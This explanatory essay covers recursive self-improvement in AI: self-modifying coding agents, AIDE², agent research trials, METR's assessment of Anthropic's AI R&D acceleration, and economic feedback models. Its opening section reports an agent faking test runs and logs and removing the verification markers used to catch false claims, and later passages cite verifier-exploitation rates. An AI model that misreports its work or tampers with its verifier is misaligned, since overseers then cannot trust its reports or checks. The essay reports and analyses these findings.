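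However, the system modified only part of itself. The weights of the underlying language model stayed fixed, as did the procedure for choosing agents and maintaining the archive. The researchers left changes to that procedure for future work. An agent that starts with poor tools can gain a lot from better ones, but these gains may run out.

The system also cheated. An agent sometimes claimed to have run tests when it had not, and wrote a fake log of the results. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored it using markers that showed when an agent had really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which the checking program needed to detect false claims. An agent that can rewrite its own code may also be able to rewrite part of its verifier, unless the developers keep the verifier out of its reach.

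### Choosing agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high coding scores, on the assumption that a better coder will also produce better successors. Later work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that this assumption is often wrong, because an agent's coding score did not closely match its potential for further improvement.

They therefore judged each agent by how well its clade performed, meaning the agent together with all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure "clade-level metaproductivity". Suppose agent A solves 40% of problems but none of its descendants solves more than 42%, while agent B solves 35% and has a descendant that solves 55%. A search based on clades would choose B, even though A has the higher score.

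Even in coding, where the skills needed for tasks and for self-improvement overlap so much, an agent's task score is an unreliable guide to what its successors will achieve. The clade measure is more relevant but takes far more resources, because researchers have to create and test the descendants first.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can change the procedure that produces their modifications, and have improved performance in several domains. This removes one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's limits, but developers still need a reliable way to tell whether a change to the procedure helped.

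### AIDE² and the claim of recursive self-improvement

In July 2026, Weco AI announced AIDE², a system with two loops. The inner loop is AIDE, a research agent that writes machine-learning programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. The outer loop rewrites this agent, as Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* explains. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that Weco called the result the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works.

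The outer loop ran for eight days without human help and produced seven successive versions of the inner agent, according to theinnermostloop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026*. The final version outperformed one that Weco's experts had tuned by hand over two years. The inner agent's rate of exploiting its verifier also fell from 63% to 34%. The outer loop applied the idea of hidden tests to agent design by judging each version on a hidden measure that the inner agent could not manipulate, so agents that relied on cheating gained no advantage.

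These are a company's claims about its own product. If they hold up, an automated process can improve a research agent faster than experts did, at least as measured in days. But the comparison with hand-tuning doesn't show that the process was recursive. It would be recursive if the seventh version, put in charge of the outer loop, would improve research agents faster than the original could.

### Why research is harder to verify than code

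AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine work on problems that a program can score, but much of AI research is harder to score, even when the final product is code.

One reason is that a test suite may run in seconds, but finding out whether a new training method works can require training a model. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows how much work it takes to find improvements even when the goal is precise. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% speed-up, with most of this time going into ideas that did not work. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or almost three years of full-time work by one person.

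METR then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. Human experts also made slow progress on this problem. METR estimates that human work cost about $2,500 per percentage point of speed-up, so $10,000 would have bought only about 4%.

Small gains are also hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose a researcher compares two models that each answer about half of a test's questions correctly. With 500 questions, chance alone often produces a difference of 3 points. To detect a true difference of 1 point with reasonable confidence, the researcher would need about 20,000 questions. Scores also vary between training runs of the same model that use different random numbers, and adding questions can't remove that variation.

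An automated researcher makes this problem worse by trying many ideas. If it tests 100 useless changes on 500 questions each, the best of them will appear to improve the score by 5 to 6 points. If it keeps that change, it will build its next experiment on a false discovery. Repeating the best experiments would catch most of these errors, but would use computation that could have gone to new ideas. And a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, which the researcher can find out only by running a trial that takes much more computation.

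There is no test for whether a research question is worth asking. A program can measure whether a new method trains a model 2% faster, but not whether training speed was the right thing to study. Researchers sometimes learn years later that a question was important, or that it was based on a mistake.

### Giving agents a whole research question

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS conference submissions. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars of computation to answer each question. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not find the answers online. The papers' authors graded the results, and they knew the subject much better than an ordinary reviewer would.

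The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, had a similar outcome.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. The authors may also have favoured their own approach, having already spent months on the same question. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) present a contrary case with AI agents that work as automated alignment researchers, so success may depend heavily on the kind of question. Still, we would expect this contrast between the engineering and the research if models have learned most from tasks with reliable verifiers. An agent gets an error message when its code crashes, but not when it spends three days on an experiment that could never answer the question.

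This limit may not prevent all recursive improvement. If engineering takes up much of researchers' time, automating it would speed up research even if people still chose all the questions. The best evidence on the size of this effect is the experience of AI companies.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

In one test, Anthropic has Claude speed up code that trains a small model. *When AI builds itself* reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with an earlier model to about 52 times with a later one. This is a large improvement on a fixed task, but it does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster, because its engineers have already optimised the real training code and much less waste is left to remove. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents also started from highly optimised code, and their gains were small.

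In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The figure doesn't measure how much that work contributed to progress. If Claude led a quarter of the projects but people led the ones that mattered most, progress might be only slightly faster.

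Anthropic's developers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to The Decoder. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

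Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how eight times as much code would affect research output. He concluded that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that a researcher's total output more than doubles. One such model multiplies the inputs to research together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If coding has a power of 1/3 and the other inputs stay the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or exactly twice as much research. The assumption about the code is a strong one, since models may write longer code than people do, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

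Anthropic's own overall assessment was more cautious. Its August 2026 Risk Report said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had also become less confident in this judgement because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, however, that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private version's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

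METR, an outside reviewer, has questioned this kind of evidence before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and argued that the report did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

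### METR's assessment

Anthropic later gave METR much more access. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and records of AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

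The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, and it was about 1.7 without the newest of them.

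The result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

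The estimates of how much AI helps vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Staff's own output, March survey | 4 times |
| Staff's own productivity, October polls | About 12 times |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| METR's judgement of overall progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times |

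Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence. Employees had answered quickly and informally on Slack. Even if their answers were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by much less. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, and everything else becomes 12 times faster, the whole project runs only about 1.8 times as fast.

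METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though this is very uncertain, and other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

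People still direct most of the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions match his own. According to his summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

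Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster. His argument is reasonable, but without that evidence outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. That judgement is more credible because Anthropic didn't pay METR for the work. However, METR's own staff disagreed about the evidence, and much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations.

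In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. A loop that uses exact verifiers would raise scores on these tasks first, so the index could rise twice as fast while the ability to choose good research questions improved much more slowly. METR also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

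METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubling in the speed of progress could be a one-time increase or the start of a continuing acceleration. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists study the difference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that the paper uses a series of simple models of how AI could speed up AI research to examine whether to expect capabilities to grow faster than in recent years.

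The answer depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up research and how much harder the next gain is. Suppose that each time AI ability doubles, research becomes a times as fast, but the next doubling takes b times as much research because the easy discoveries have already been made. Each doubling then takes b/a times as long as the one before.

If a is 1.5 and b is 2, each doubling takes a third longer than the last, so progress slows down even though AI helps more and more. If b is only 1.2, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes about ten months and the third takes less than eight. Infinitely many doublings would then take only five years in total. That can't happen, so a or b would have to change at some point, perhaps because researchers had to wait for new chips or slow experiments.

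Recursive improvement therefore occurs whenever a is greater than 1, but it keeps accelerating only when a is greater than b. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving and Anthropic's faster research are both evidence that AI speeds up research, but they provide much less information about how quickly new discoveries become harder to find. Growth in computing power also complicates the comparison, since it can sustain progress even when the feedback from AI is too weak to do so.

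Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explore one reason the feedback might weaken. They compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. Several prominent researchers, including Andrej Karpathy and Terence Tao, have said that AI can contribute to research on its own but so far picks only the low-hanging fruit. If they are right, a new model could cause a burst of progress as it finds all the improvements it can, then a slowdown when only harder ones remain. Progress would keep accelerating only if the earlier improvements helped to build a model that could find the harder ones.

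The metaphor also suggests why counting an agent's discoveries can exaggerate its contribution. People would have found many of the easy improvements fairly quickly anyway, so the agent only saves them that time. An improvement that nobody else could have found is worth much more, even if it counts the same in a list of results.

METR's findings give some support to those who expect progress to keep accelerating. METR found a speed-up, though it had thought a clear one unlikely because discoveries get harder and progress depends on growing computation. It also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

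thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The word "naive" is important, because the extrapolation assumes that the feedback will stay at least as strong as AI takes over the parts of research that are hardest to verify. A year of faster benchmark growth at one company can't establish that. Stronger evidence would be a series of models that each sped up research more than the last, with similar amounts of computation and on work that people had chosen for its importance rather than because it was easy to score.
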